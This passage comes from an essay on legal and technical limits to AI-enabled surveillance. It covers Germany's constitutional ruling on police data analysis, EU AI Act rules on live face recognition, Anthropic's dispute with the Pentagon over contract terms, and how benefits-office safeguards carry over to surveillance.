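In *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, Barez, Friend and colleagues argue that security exceptions and trade secrets let governments avoid such checks even in democracies. Garfinkel proposed zero-knowledge proofs to address secrecy. Such a proof would have shown the Dutch court that SyRI applied the same model to everyone, but not whether the model was any good.

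### When watching no longer takes people

A former police chief in Ridgeland, Mississippi, compared license plate readers to an officer at the roadside with a notepad. Ridgeland has more than 50 cameras, according to EFF. Staffing 50 posts around the clock would take 210 officers working 40 hours a week, in a city of about 25,000 people. No city of that size would pay for that many officers, so nobody needed a law to prevent such surveillance.

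Language models remove a similar limit on reading. An agency with 100 analysts who each read 1,000 messages a day has to choose which 100,000 messages matter most. If software can read every message, the agency no longer has to choose. It also needs fewer employees who might object or tell an inspector. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, argues that Germany needs new legal limits on police data analysis because these human limits are becoming obsolete.

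But scarce labour was a crude protection, because it shielded people planning murders as well as those planning marches. Garfinkel worried that technologies such as synthetic biology might one day let small groups kill very large numbers of people, in which case a missed plot would do far more harm. The better reply to the labour objection is that legislators can replace the old practical limit with a legal one.

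Under a state law, police in the German state of Hesse used a platform called hessenDATA, built on Palantir's software, thousands of times a year to link records from separate databases. Hamburg had a similar law but had not yet used it. In *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the Federal Constitutional Court accepted the states' argument that conventional searches could miss signs of serious crime, especially under time pressure. But it found both laws unconstitutional because they allowed police to analyse almost unlimited data by almost any method.

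The court tied the required justification to how much the software can reveal:

- Broad analysis needs an "identifiable danger" to something as important as life, limb or liberty.
- More limited analysis can serve to prevent less serious crimes, but still generally needs an identifiable danger.
- If the law limits the data and methods so tightly that police learn no more than they could by slow manual work, it may be enough to respect the purposes for which they collected the data.

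The last rule turns the limit that labour once set into a legal test. This test is hard to apply because 210 officers could in theory do what Ridgeland's cameras do, so the court asked what an authority could "realistically" find out. The court also judged the laws by what they permitted rather than by what the software could do at the time, so the states could not defend a broad power by pointing to the software's limited capabilities.

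The ruling also matters for software that screens data before a person sees it, because the court held that automated analysis interferes with the rights of everyone whose data it uses, including people it never flags. Botta (2026) goes further in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, arguing that merging police databases is a serious interference even before anyone analyses them, because it pools data on victims and witnesses with data on suspects. Screening software often depends on such a pool, though secure computation can sometimes avoid the need for one. Garfinkel cites a method for finding tax fraud by comparing companies' accounts without collecting them, which he believed Estonia had used. But secure computation is much easier to apply to a precise question, such as whether a sale matches a purchase, than to an open search for anything suspicious.

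Legislators responded to the ruling with a wave of new federal and state laws on police analysis, described in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle, 2026). GFF, the group behind the original complaints, reports in *Information and resources on automated data analysis* that the court declined in February 2026 to hear its case against North Rhine-Westphalia, which had rewritten its law. GFF's complaints against Bavaria's law and Hesse's new one are pending. GFF also says that Bavarian police used their version of the analysis for at least a year without a legal basis.

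### Live face recognition under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets some of its strictest limits on live face recognition. Since February 2025 it has barred police from using biometric software to identify people in public places in real time, unless this is strictly necessary to:

- find particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people
- prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a real threat of a terrorist attack
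- locate a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

Even then, the country must have passed a law allowing it. The force has to assess the effect on fundamental rights and get approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency it can start first and apply within 24 hours, but if the judge or authority refuses, it must stop and delete the results. A match alone cannot justify a police decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone. In the million-face example, police could not search for all 100 wanted people if some were wanted for shoplifting.

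These limits have large gaps. The Act does not cover systems used only for national security or defence. Searching recorded footage counts only as high-risk, so a police force that films a march today and identifies the marchers next week faces lighter rules, which do not apply until December 2027. According to Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, police analysis platforms usually count as high-risk too.

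### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the United States, the AI company Anthropic let national-security agencies use its Claude models but used its contracts to prohibit "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on the court's opinion, reports that in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts, and that Anthropic refused those terms on 26 February. Five days later Hegseth declared that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk", and the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

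Two courts have since reached different results. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found that the designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but could not punish the company more widely for refusing its terms. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a 2018 procurement law. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, which Morse expects the full court to grant (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

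The Pentagon can reasonably argue that voters can remove a government but not a supplier's board, and that a company that decides how the state may use its product is making public policy. But "any lawful use" protects people only as far as the law does, and surveillance law has gaps. American agencies have bought location data from brokers without a warrant, and at least one legal interpretation related to Section 702 is secret. Whichever side is right, a contract is also a weak substitute for legislation, because the government can buy from another company and the company can change its terms. Congress could publicly define mass surveillance and prohibit it regardless of which AI model an agency uses.

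A government that wants to change the rules could also change limits built into software. *Security without Dystopia* proposes combining several such limits, including a fixed "query budget", filters on what people may ask, time limits on access, and permissions that need keys from more than one body. Splitting the keys is the most useful safeguard here, because an agency would need a court or an outside inspector to agree. The essay claims that a query budget can block mass surveillance, but that is too strong if the budget counts searches. A single search for every red car near a protest could return data on thousands of people, so the budget should count the people whose data are returned.

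### What carries over from benefits decisions

Most safeguards that work in a benefits office also work, with changes, in a police force or an intelligence agency. The main exceptions are those that depend on the person affected.

| Safeguard | In surveillance |
|---|---|
| Legal power and limits | Carries over, but the law must also limit the data, the methods and the number of people searched |
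| Logs | Carry over if they cover every way of singling a person out, unlike those for the FBI's old filtering tool |
| Human review | Carries over, but reviewers should expect most alerts to be wrong |
| Audit of results | Carries over, with volunteers on watchlists and random samples of closed cases |
| Publication | Carries over for rules, totals and error rates, but not for watchlists or current targets |
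| Notice and reasons | Often only afterwards, and sometimes never |
| Appeal | Works for open measures, and rarely for secret ones |

Live face recognition is partly an exception, because police can put up signs and a person they stop knows at once. Someone stopped by mistake can often show identification, much as a benefits claimant can send a payslip, though only after an unpleasant public stop. People whose data is analysed secretly have no such chance to correct a mistake. GFF points out that the people whose data German police analyse do not know about it. Clarke adds that someone under suspicion may in effect have to prove their innocence without being told why they are suspected.

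Some legal systems help people discover or challenge secret surveillance. American law generally requires courts to ensure that people named in a wiretap order are told about it within 90 days of its end, although a judge can postpone this. In Britain, anyone who suspects unlawful surveillance can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal without first proving that it happened, and the tribunal can examine secret files. Agencies could also notify people by default once secrecy no longer protects an investigation, and have a judge approve each exception.

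Even good substitutes lose information that an agency cannot easily get elsewhere. HMRC discovered most of its Child Benefit mistakes because families wrote back. If software wrongly marks someone as dangerous and police watch them for a year without arresting them, that person receives no letter and cannot point out the mistake. An inspector would have to reopen a random sample of those files and check the original facts with someone outside the investigation, and would need the power to delete the mark.
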